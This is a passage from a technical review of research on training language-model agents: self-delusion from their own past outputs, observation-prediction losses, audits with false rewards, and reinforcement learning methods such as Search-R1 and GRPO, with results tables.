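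Schmied and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest model on 32,000 games played by a standard bandit algorithm, and it then played about as well as the algorithm. This fits the theory, because the algorithm chooses its arms from the visible history alone and uses no hidden information that could mislead an imitator.

A result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) is closer to predictor-policy incoherence. Each turn, a model had to look up a word's number in a list and add it to a running total. The researchers inserted wrong totals into the model's earlier answers and counted a later answer as correct if it added the new number properly to the previous total. The more wrong totals the history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected. The model seems to infer from the errors that whoever wrote the text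 is bad at addition, and to continue in the same way, although the researchers did not test this explanation specifically.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to think before answering, whose accuracy stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training rewards models for succeeding at the task rather than for producing likely continuations. They also note that the software removed the thoughts from earlier turns, so the models reasoned afresh each turn. To see whether the problem occurs in realistic tasks, they read failed trajectories that other researchers had annotated, and judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop looked similar. These estimates are rough because repeating a mistake can have many causes.

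### What labels can fix

Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a token $x$ and its intervened version $\mathrm{do}(x)$ as two different symbols. Labels in a prompt, or roles in a list of messages, make almost exactly this distinction. They let the model distinguish its own guess that "The lettuce is in the fridge" from an observation with the same wording. Ortega and colleagues compare interventions to a mechanism in the brain that sends the senses a copy of each movement command, so that the brain can distinguish the body's own movements from outside events. According to one hypothesis, this mechanism is why people can't tickle themselves.

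The model still has to learn how the label should affect its predictions. With three tokens that can each take two values, there are $2^3=8$ possible histories. If each token can also be either an action or an observation, there are $4^3=64$, and each needs its own prediction. Conversations have a similar range of possible histories, because almost any sentence could come from either side.

Worked examples can lead a model to treat its own actions as evidence of the answer. A person wrote the actions in ReAct's prompts, and may well have known where each search would lead. If so, the choices labeled "Action" in those examples are evidence of the answer, because they reflect knowledge the model doesn't have. The real observations that the program inserts are more dependable, because they can correct a delusion even if the model has misread its own action.

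*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports what is probably the closest test of self-delusion in a large language model. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and then to give a final answer. The second prompt showed the model's first answer in one condition and replaced it with "xx" in the other. The first answer contained no new evidence, but showing it raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all conditions, some of which included advice from a fictional second model, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden.

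The researchers then told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, and the effect vanished. Gemma clearly used the information about who had written the answer, but in the opposite way to what the theory recommends, which is to give no weight to its own answer and some weight to someone else's. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a drive for self-consistency. It would also make sense for a model that predicts human text, because people usually stand by their answers.

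The model usually overcame the bias when the evidence was clear. In one task, it only had to say which of two numbers was even. When the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one, the model changed that wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when a user wrote it, but ended its turn without correcting it when the claim was in its own reply. On average, 14 open models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. The user or model label may not explain the whole difference, because the model was starting a new turn in the first case and continuing an old one in the second. The effect also seems smaller for natural errors. When Tsui presented errors that models had really made as a user's,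 the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Tsui traces the gap to the training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning collections, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections for reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3% without any training. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples in which a model corrects itself reduced it by 76.0%, with the role labels unchanged.

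## Does fine-tuning on observations make a model act better?

Learning to predict observations has often made small language models act better, usually by a few percentage points, but it has made some act worse. Some of the gain can appear even when the observations in the training data are wrong.

### Two losses and a mask

At every step of a recorded trajectory, a model can learn to write the action, to predict what the environment returned, or both. Each has its own loss:

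$$L_{\text{action}}=-\log p_\theta(a_t\mid h_t),\qquad L_{\text{observation}}=-\log p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which both losses change. The loss mask determines how much each token counts. If $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $m_i$ its weight in the mask, the training loss is

$$L=-\frac{\sum_i m_i\log p_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

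The usual mask sets $m_i$ to 1 for thoughts and actions and to 0 for everything else. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a model on 30,395 tool-use demonstrations with this mask.

*What Broke & Why* defends this mask by warning that a model that learns to write tool results may invent them instead of calling the tool, and that the developer won't notice because the loss keeps falling. This is a real danger if nothing stops the model after its action. But if the scaffold ends the model's turn there, the model can't write an observation, and it's less clear why learning to predict one should do harm.

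Length is a more practical problem. Suppose an action of 200 tokens opens a web page of 3,000 tokens. If every token has the same weight, the observation accounts for 3,000/3,200, or 94%, of the loss, and the model trains mostly on menus and product descriptions. A smaller weight $\lambda$ for observation tokens reduces their share to

$$\frac{3000\lambda}{200+3000\lambda},$$

which is 43% for $\lambda=0.05$. This is a share of the weight, not of the learning, because a token that the model already predicts well has almost no effect on it.

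### A history in place of the state

Researchers often describe the observation loss as conditioned on the state, but a language model has only a history. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* uses "state" to mean the text the agent can access, such as a web page or a tool's output. The actual state can be far larger. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a company's digital workspace. The state there includes the contents of millions of files, while an observation may be a single customer record.

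The best prediction from a history is therefore an average over all the states that fit it:

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=\sum_{s_t,\,s_{t+1}}p(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,p(s_t\mid h_t)$$

In the ALFWorld kitchen, a model can learn that opening the fridge produces a list of its contents, and that fridges often contain eggs. But it can't tell from the history that this particular fridge contains one egg and two potatoes, so some of the loss will remain however long the model is trained.

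The last factor, $p(s_t\mid h_t)$, leaves out the latest action, which is correct only if the model chose that action from the history alone. An expert may have used information that isn't in the history, so a model that learns to predict observations only from an expert's records is vulnerable to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. Records of what happened after the model's own actions avoid this problem.

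### From whole trajectories to a controlled comparison

Yao and colleagues trained models on observations in 2022, although they weren't testing the effect of doing so. They collected 3,000 ReAct trajectories that ended in a correct answer and fine-tuned the two smaller PaLM models to write all the text after the question, including the observations. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method used with the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method used with the 540-billion-parameter model.

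Fine-tuning on bare answers or on chains of thought worked much less well. Yao and colleagues explain that this teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them invented, while training on trajectories teaches it how to look facts up. This is a good argument for training on trajectories, but it doesn't show whether the observation loss helps, because they didn't train a version with the observations masked. Toolformer's arithmetic improved even with its calls disabled, but that work lacks the same comparison.

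*Don't Mask the Environment* compares two copies of the same Qwen3 model, trained on the same 50,000 trajectories of work in a computer terminal. One copy was trained with the usual mask on the observations, and the other with full weight on them. Observations made up about 45% of the tokens. Both copies then had the same reinforcement learning from task outcomes, without any observation loss. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on aider-polyglot, which has 225 code-editing tasks of a kind that the models had not trained on. Pass@16 is the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts.

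| Model, test and stage | Loss on actions only | Loss on actions and observations |
|:--|--:|--:|
| 4B, Terminal-Bench, one attempt, before reinforcement learning | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 4B, Terminal-Bench, one attempt, after | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 8B, Terminal-Bench, one attempt, after | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| 8B, Terminal-Bench, pass@16, after | 23.6 | 27.0 |
| 4B, aider-polyglot, one attempt, after | 9.7 | 13.9 |

Before reinforcement learning, the observation loss made little difference to the 4B model and made the 8B model slightly worse. This is much less harm than *What Broke & Why* predicts. After reinforcement learning, the results differed more, and the models trained with the observation loss mostly did better. But the differences amount to few tasks. The 8B model's pass@16 scores, for example, correspond to 24 and 21 tasks solved.

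With the usual mask, which limits fine-tuning to actions, the model became worse at predicting terminal output than it was before any fine-tuning. The copy trained on both actions and observations kept this ability. It also kept a wider range of plausible commands during reinforcement learning, especially in details such as file paths and options, which would explain why it gained most from repeated attempts. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature of the action-only 8B model until its choices were equally varied, it didn't solve any additional tasks, so more randomness alone doesn't produce this benefit.

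### Trying what the expert didn't do

Expert trajectories show the result of only one action at each step. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, the model also proposes several alternative actions at each of these steps, and the researchers execute them and record what the environment returns. The model trains first on predicting all these results, then on imitating the expert. This requires no reward, which is useful for websites that don't confirm whether a form was filled in correctly.

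The next table compares this method with imitation alone for Llama-3.1-8B, using the same number of training steps for both. In the alternative shown in the last column, the model uses the same extra results to compare outcomes, explains in writing why the expert's action was better, and trains on the explanation together with the action. The numbers are success rates in percent, except for SearchQA, where they measure the overlap between the answer and the reference.

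| Test | Imitation | Predicting results first | Explaining the expert's choice |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (calls to programming tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
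| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Prediction also beat imitation on all eight tests for two smaller models, and it seems to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Prediction with an eighth of the expert trajectories on WebShop, or half on ALFWorld, beat imitation of the full set. The advantage grew on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 63.3% to 78.1%.

The explanations did much better on ScienceWorld and TravelPlanner, where the model has to keep track of several constraints. The environment may respond predictably to an itinerary that is over budget, so learning to predict that response doesn't teach the model to stay within the budget.

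### Observations during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning from task outcomes, the model learns almost nothing from many trajectories. A common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the actions from the better ones more likely. If every attempt fails, none is better than the others. But the terminal still returns output after each command, such as an error message or a file listing, and the model could learn from that.

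Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, added the observation loss to GRPO:

$$L=L_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda L_{\text{observation}}$$

The observation loss is averaged over the length of the observations, so a long file listing does not outweigh the actions merely because it is long. Adding this loss takes very little extra computation, because the model already computes a probability for every token when it trains on its actions. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3-8B trained with the observation loss succeeded in 23 of 445 attempts (5.17%), against 12 (2.70%) with GRPO alone. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 48 (10.79%), against 23 (5.17%). A Qwen3-8B model that had already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations gained almost nothing on this test, going from 34 successes to 35, though it improved clearly on three easier ones.

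The weight on the observation loss has to be small. Weights between 0.01 and 0.05 helped, but at 0.1 the model's actions stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, training could collapse, with the model choosing commands whose output was easy to predict and useless. The observation loss doesn't directly reward a model for choosing such commands. Presumably it changed the shared parameters so much that the task reward could no longer correct them.

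*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes PaW, which uses two masks in the same training pass. One selects the action tokens for the reinforcement learning loss, and the other selects the observation tokens for the prediction loss. The model reads from left to right, so the observation can't influence the probability of the action before it. Lu and colleagues also made three changes to keep the observation loss from doing damage.

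PaW first drops the quarter of the steps at which the model was surest of its action, because the model has little to learn from them. It then reduces the effect of unpredictable tokens. The ordinary loss, $-\log p$, pushes up the score of the correct token with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. PaW instead uses the loss $1-p$, which pushes with a strength of $p(1-p)$. For a random product code with $p=0.01$, the strength falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. PaW also leaves out tokens with a probability above 0.2, because the model has learned them well enough. Finally, it gives the observation loss less weight on tasks the model does well. The weight is $1-\bar R/R_{\max}$, where $\bar R$ is the average reward over several attempts at a task and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, so a task that the model solves in six of eight attempts has a weight of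 0.25.

Lu and colleagues also trained versions with the ordinary loss or with false observations. These are the success rates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percent.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|:--|--:|--:|
| GRPO alone | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| PaW | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| PaW with the ordinary observation loss | 68.5 | 57.2 |
| PaW with actions and observations shuffled | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| PaW with random tokens as observations | 69.8 | 60.8 |

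Training on observations with the ordinary loss was worse than leaving them out. It helped with PaW's gentler loss, but only if each observation actually resulted from its action. The gains were smaller when the model already did well without it. The 7B model rose from 77.6% to 80.6% on ALFWorld, and from 90.8% to 91.8% with a better reinforcement learning method. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 4.0% to 62.2% on WebShop. With GRPO alone, the Llama model almost never earned a reward, so the observations gave it something to learn from until it began to succeed.

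### Choosing what to predict

Even a gentle loss spends effort on text that has no bearing on the task. DGS-WM, which Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, describe, selects the useful parts of each observation. It splits a search result into sentences, shows the model one sentence at a time in place of the full result, and measures how likely the model's real next response becomes:

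$$s_j=\frac{1}{|u|}\log p(u\mid h_t,a_t,c_j)$$

Here $c_j$ is the sentence and $u$ is the response, which has $|u|$ tokens. If a search returns a long article on a film and the model next searches for the director, the sentence that names the director will score highest. Only sentences that score at least half a standard deviation above the average become targets. The whole article is still in the model's context when it acts.

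On questions that need several facts, Qwen3-1.7B scored 18.9% with GRPO alone, 17.7% with the full-observation loss from *ECHO* and 22.1% with DGS-WM. On WebShop it scored 37.8%, 40.4% and 43.2%. Ran and colleagues made twelve more comparisons with other models and reinforcement learning methods. Predicting the full observation lowered the score in five of them, while DGS-WM raised it in all twelve, though often by only about a point.

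The selection score reflects what the model did next, not whether that was a good idea. If the model follows a misleading sentence, DGS-WM will treat that sentence as valuable. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) also notes this weakness.

*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the observation with a text about how the environment works. In its method, AAWM, the model first writes three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could change its next action. A search through recorded steps from many trajectories finds relevant evidence. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, uses this evidence to answer the questions and correct the beliefs, and the smaller model trains on the resulting text. The smaller model then trains to imitate 32 expert trajectories and, in some tests, trains further with GRPO.

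| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No prediction stage | Next observation | AAWM |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| ALFWorld, after imitation | 12.0 | 3.1 | 24.7 |
| ALFWorld, after GRPO | 74.0 | 76.8 | 83.1 |
| WebShop, after imitation | 4.2 | 2.1 | 10.7 |
| WebShop, after GRPO | 59.4 | 67.2 | 73.4 |

The recorded results seem to matter, because ALFWorld success after imitation rose only to 14.8% when a similar large model wrote its reasoning without them. The targets are not always right, however. Three language models judged by majority vote that the recorded results supported them in 80% of cases, and people who checked a small sample put the figure at 70%.

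The middle column appears to contradict *Early Experience*, where predicting the next observation always helped. The results probably differ because of the imitation stage. *Early Experience* followed prediction with training on the full set of expert trajectories, while Cai and colleagues used only 32. A model that has just been trained to write observations may need a lot of imitation training before it acts well again. Too little imitation training can't be the whole explanation, though, because the results were still mixed in a further test on four environments with a larger set of trajectories. Predicting raw observations raised success on science tasks from 70.2% to 79.8% but lowered it on WebShop from 94.5% to 83.0%.

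### Predicting before acting

All of these methods make their predictions before the model is deployed. The deployed model writes an action and waits for the real result. Other systems predict results while they work, so that they can compare actions before taking one. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* describes a typical arrangement in which one model proposes several actions, a second predicts the result of each, a third scores the predictions, and the program executes the best action.

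This is most useful when a mistake is hard to undo. If an agent tries several plans in a real company database and one of them deletes a record, the other plans can no longer use it. Li and colleagues therefore have a simulator look up facts in the real system with read-only tools and work out what each action would return. On the easiest tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate rose from 57% with one simulated attempt to 91% with 16 to choose from. With a simpler simulator that predicted the results in a single step, without looking anything up, it rose from 26% to 38%.

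When a program uses predictions to choose actions, a false prediction can make it choose the wrong one. When prediction serves only as training, its accuracy affects the model's actions much less directly. The model might improve because it understands its environment better, or because of some other effect of the training.

### An audit with false observations

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They studied RWML, a method that rewards a model for correct predictions. Qwen2.5-7B reads the history of an ALFWorld game and the latest action, reasons about the action's effect, and writes a prediction of the next observation. A second model measures how similar the prediction is to a target text. The reward is 1 if the similarity exceeds 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and GRPO then updates the weights. The model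 trained on 20,000 such steps and never received a reward for completing a chore.

Che and colleagues trained three versions of the model that differed only in the reward. With true targets, the model had to match the observation that came next. With mismatched targets, it had to match an observation from some other step, so a prediction about a fridge might earn a reward for resembling a description of a desk. In the third version, a coin flip determined the reward.

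They then had each version play ALFWorld, with 64 attempts per task. In one setting the prompt listed the currently possible actions, and in the other it gave only the general form of each command. All figures are percentages. "Repeated steps" are those in which the agent repeated a cycle of observations and actions.

| Reward in training | Correct predictions | One attempt, with list | Pass@64, with list | Repeated steps, with list | One attempt, no list | Pass@64, no list | Repeated steps, no list |
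|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 24.7 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 66.3 |
| True targets | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 52.9 | 11.2 |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 2.1 | 14.5 | 70.8 | 6.1 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 74.1 | 4.7 |

With the list of actions, true targets raised single-attempt success by 25.8 points. Mismatched targets produced 89% of that gain, although they made the model much worse at predicting observations. Coin flips produced 73% of the gain but gave the best pass@64. Without the list, true targets did worse than both controls on both measures. The model with true targets also wrote commands that the game couldn't execute on 65% of its steps, compared with 50% with mismatched targets. It is unclear why better predictions went with worse commands.

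An agent's predictions and actions can be only loosely connected. In one game, an agent trained on mismatched targets stood in front of a microwave, holding an apple. It predicted that heating the apple there wouldn't work and considered the stove, but then tried the microwave anyway. The apple heated up and the agent completed the task.

Rewards decided by coin flips favour no answer over any other on average, so their main effect cancels out. That leaves the side effects of the training method, such as its limit on large updates and its small bonus for varied output, to explain what the model learned. Che and colleagues did not test these separately, but they point to earlier work in which uninformative rewards also raised scores in mathematics.

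The model's behaviour also changed after training. The untrained model spent 63% of its steps on actions that didn't execute, even with the list in its prompt. After training, this fell to between 14% and 20%, and the loops nearly disappeared. The trained models also reconsidered their choices more often, in 11.7% of steps with coin flips compared with 6.0% without training. That measure is rough, since a manual check confirmed only 40 of 60 cases. Much of the improvement could come from correcting a few repeated mistakes in a model that could barely play before training.

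Che and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the reward with a teacher that could see the target. The student solved 29.3% of tasks in one attempt with true observations and 26.7% with mismatched ones. On ScienceWorld, no version got above 2%, which is too low to reveal much. On VisualWebArena, where an agent uses websites through screenshots, coin-flip rewards raised pass@64 from 34.8% to 39.8% (from 70 to 80 of 201 tasks). Random rewards can therefore help, but Che and colleagues did not test true targets on VisualWebArena, so we can't tell how those would have compared.

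### How much of the case survives

The audit seriously weakens any claim based on comparing a trained model with an untrained one. The RWML paper reported a rise on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6% with the same Qwen model, but training on mismatched targets produced a rise at least as large. Such a rise alone is therefore not good evidence that predicting the world helps an agent act. The 2.7-point lead of true over mismatched targets is not very secure either, because RWML's success rate varied by about 2 points between training runs and the audit reports only one trained model for each reward.

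The correct observations may still have helped. Che and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the model's predictions for the same step, so that a good prediction could receive a bad one's score. Shuffling lowered single-attempt success by 8.9 points with true targets and by 2.8 points with mismatched ones. They also cite a controlled study of Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning.

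The evidence for PaW is stronger because Lu and colleagues compared it with a model already trained with GRPO, so both scores include any benefit from reinforcement learning itself. With shuffled observations, PaW kept only 2.2 points of its 7.9-point gain on ALFWorld and almost none of its gain on WebShop. The audit had the opposite result, but the two experiments measure different things. The audit trained a weak model without rewards for finishing chores, and its best version reached 37.3%. Lu and colleagues brought the same 7B model to 77.6% using GRPO with those rewards. Once a model no longer loops or writes invalid commands, learning what its actions do may be one of the few benefits it can still get from observations.

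ECHO and DGS-WM also have a GRPO baseline, but neither includes the test with shuffled observations. *Early Experience* compares its method with a well-trained imitator, so the audit's objection applies to it less directly, though training on false results might have produced some of its gains too. The audit did not test the plain loss on observation tokens, which most of these methods use. In RWML, the model writes its own prediction and receives one score for the whole prediction, whereas the plain loss gives it the correct answer for every token.

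The larger uncertainty is whether these results hold for larger models. Most of these experiments use models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in text games, simple shops and terminals. *Early Experience* includes one model with 70 billion, which still improved on web tasks. A leading model has presumably already trained on vast amounts of terminal output and many web pages, so it may learn much less from predicting more of them.

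A developer who already trains a small agent with reinforcement learning can test a light observation loss with little extra training time. In PaW, it added about 2%. The developer should also run a version with shuffled observations, because any improvement that remains doesn't come from knowing what the actions do.

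## What does end-to-end training add to a prompted loop?

An agent trained end to end runs in the same kind of loop as ReAct, in which the model writes a thought and an action, a program executes the action and inserts the observation, and the model continues. Training changes the model's weights, which prompting leaves as they are. The model attempts tasks inside the loop many thousands of times, and the updates make the text it wrote in successful attempts more likely. In one comparison on websites, a model with 8 billion parameters completed 8.5% of tasks with prompting alone and 44.8% after imitation and reinforcement learning.

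In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Their prompt describes a format but contains no worked examples. The model reasons between one pair of tags, writes search queries between another and gives its final answer between a third. When it closes a query, the program stops generation, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the three best passages between a fourth pair. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." An attempt ends when the model answers or after four actions.

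One question was where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model trained with the same kind of reward as Search-R1, but without a search engine, wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Search-R1 looked up the perfume, found Britney Spears's name in the observation, and looked up her birthplace, which is McComb, Mississippi. It already had the answer at that point, but it searched for McComb before giving it. Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as the model checking its conclusion.

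### From one reward to hundreds of tokens

The reward in Search-R1 is 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Training has to turn this one number into changes in the probabilities of hundreds of tokens. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, $R(\tau)$ its reward and $\theta$ the model's weights, and let $a_t$ include any thoughts the model writes before an action. The probability of the trajectory is

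$$p_\theta(\tau)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).$$

The gradient of the expected reward, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[R(\tau)]=\mathbb E\bigl[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\bigr]=\mathbb E\Bigl[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Bigr].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the observation terms drop out because the search engine's response to a given query doesn't depend on the model's weights. The weights influence which query the engine receives, but the action terms account for that.

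With rewards of 0 and 1, this formula learns directly only from successes. GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same task, also uses the failures. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, applied it to an agent that operates websites. Each attempt $i$ in a group gets an advantage, which takes the place of $R(\tau)$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

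Suppose the model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$, so

$$A_{\text{success}}=\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}=+1.73,\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=\frac{0-0.25}{0.433}=-0.58.$$

The update pushes up the probability of every token that the model wrote in the two successful attempts, and pushes down the tokens of the other six with a third of the force. The same calculation for other groups shows that a rare success counts for more than a common one:

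| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|--:|--:|--:|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

This is a crude way to assign credit. If the McComb trajectory were one of two successes, its unnecessary third search would get the same +1.73 as the search that found the perfume. A sensible search in a failed attempt gets −0.58. These errors tend to cancel only over many groups, because useful actions appear more often in successes than in failures.

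Developers rarely start with this kind of training because, as the top row shows, the model doesn't change if all eight attempts fail. Wei and colleagues first trained their models to imitate 9,460 recorded trajectories so that some attempts would succeed.

Jin and colleagues mostly used PPO, an older method that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward and doesn't need a group. GRPO learned faster, but its reward sometimes collapsed late in training. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, PPO ended at 43.1% of answers correct and GRPO at 35.0%. With the three other models they compared, GRPO was ahead by about one percentage point.

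### Masking the retrieved text

According to the derivation, observations should be left out of the gradient, but it is easy to include them by mistake because they sit in the same sequence as everything else. Training would then treat Wikipedia passages as the model's own behaviour. The model would learn to recite the passages it had retrieved after a success, and to assign lower probability to accurate encyclopedia sentences after a failure.

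Jin and colleagues trained models with and without the passages masked. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% over seven sets of questions with the mask and 34.3% without it, and did better with the mask on all seven. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it, although it did very slightly better without it on two of the hardest sets.

This result is consistent with the experiments in which predicting observations helped. Those methods use a separate loss, usually with a small weight, that always raises the probability of the real observation. An unmasked policy gradient raises or lowers that probability depending on whether the attempt succeeded, regardless of whether the passage was accurate.

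The mask depends on who wrote a token, whatever its subject. In *R-Search* (2025), the model also writes out evidence from the retrieved documents. The mask excludes the documents from the loss but keeps the evidence, because the model selected and worded it.

### One base model, several treatments

Wei and colleagues' experiment is the clearest comparison of prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning because it applies all three to the same two models. They tested the models on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website, including a forum, a map and an online shop. Reinforcement learning used 647 other tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

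| Model | Prompting | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1 | 20.0 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5 | 20.6 | 44.8 |

For both models, reinforcement learning added at least as much as imitation had. Training Llama to imitate filtered trajectories brought it only to 23.0%, so better examples alone don't seem to explain the gain. An earlier reinforcement learning method, WebRL, reached 42.4%, which suggests that using reinforcement learning matters more than which method is chosen.

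Some reinforcement learning methods train an agent on attempts by its earlier versions. Wei and colleagues show how this can fail with the example of an agent that has to log out of an account and then edit the user's profile. If the earlier version never logged out, its attempts contain no example of logging back in, and the agent may carry on as if it still had access. An agent that trains on its own current attempts, as theirs does, runs into the login page and can learn what to do there.

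The gains varied by site. Llama rose from 6.7% to 56.7% on GitLab, a site for software projects, but fell from 33.3% to 23.1% on maps. Qwen fell from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum. With only 165 tasks across five sites, some of this variation is probably due to chance. The size of the lead over imitation also depends on which imitation-trained model is used for comparison. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, the same Llama model reached only 4.9% on this test after imitation training.

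Jin and colleagues compared their search method with two prompted loops, IRCoT and Search-o1, and with a program that searches once and puts the results before the question. They measured the average percentage of answers that were exactly correct.

| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Prompted loop, IRCoT | 18.1 | 23.9 | 22.1 |
| Prompted loop, Search-o1 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |
| One search before answering | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
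| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6 | 20.7 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, base model | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1, instruction-tuned model | 32.5 | 38.5 | 43.3 |
| Search-R1, base model | 30.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

The two smaller models did better with a single automatic search than when prompted to do their own searching. They could follow the format but apparently couldn't use it well. After reinforcement learning, the loop clearly did best. The prompted rows use instruction-tuned models, so the fairest comparison for the 7B model is between 30.4% and 38.5%, not 43.1%.

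Jin and colleagues don't describe the supervised baseline as imitation of search trajectories, so it can't show how well these models would have done if trained on good demonstrations. The prompted Search-o1 also beat both 3B versions of Search-R1 on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require several facts and that Search-R1 was not trained on. Search-o1 scored 32.0%, while the Search-R1 versions scored 8.8% and 26.4%.

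Reinforcement learning can add a lot in household games. Cai and colleagues used GRPO to raise a small Qwen model's success rate on ALFWorld chores from 12% to 74%. But Rozanov and Rei's StateAct prompt also greatly improved another small Qwen model's results on ALFWorld, without training. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few more lines of prompt text can provide part of the gain from reinforcement learning.

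The evidence for coding is more limited, and the gains are smaller. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, reinforcement learning after ordinary imitation added only about one point to the smaller model's score on Terminal-Bench. In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments on the same test, a model that had first imitated expert demonstrations succeeded almost three times as often as one trained with GRPO alone. Terminal tasks seem to be so hard that a small model rarely earns a reward, which makes demonstrations more important.

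### How a laboratory does it

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax on its own models, describes the same training order as Wei and colleagues, imitation followed by reinforcement learning. For the imitation stage, MiniMax samples a very large number of attempts, keeps those that score well on a reward specific to their field, and cleans them in several steps. MiniMax's examples alternate thoughts with actions and observations, whereas older reasoning data had one long block of thought before the answer. The examples cover chat, reasoning, code and what MiniMax calls cowork.

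During reinforcement learning, MiniMax treats the model as the policy and everything outside its text generation as the environment, including the software that manages context and memory, which most people would call part of the agent. This division makes mathematical sense because gradients can change the model but not the software. It also means that the model learns to act inside a particular scaffold. Wei and colleagues similarly replaced older web pages in the context with short placeholders during training, so the model had to learn to manage without the full text of pages it had left.

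This may be why two models in *SWE-Test* each did better in their own developer's scaffold than in a neutral one. Training can also replace parts of a scaffold. Some prompted systems use one model to plan and another to carry out the plan, while *PilotRL* (2025) trains a single model to do both.

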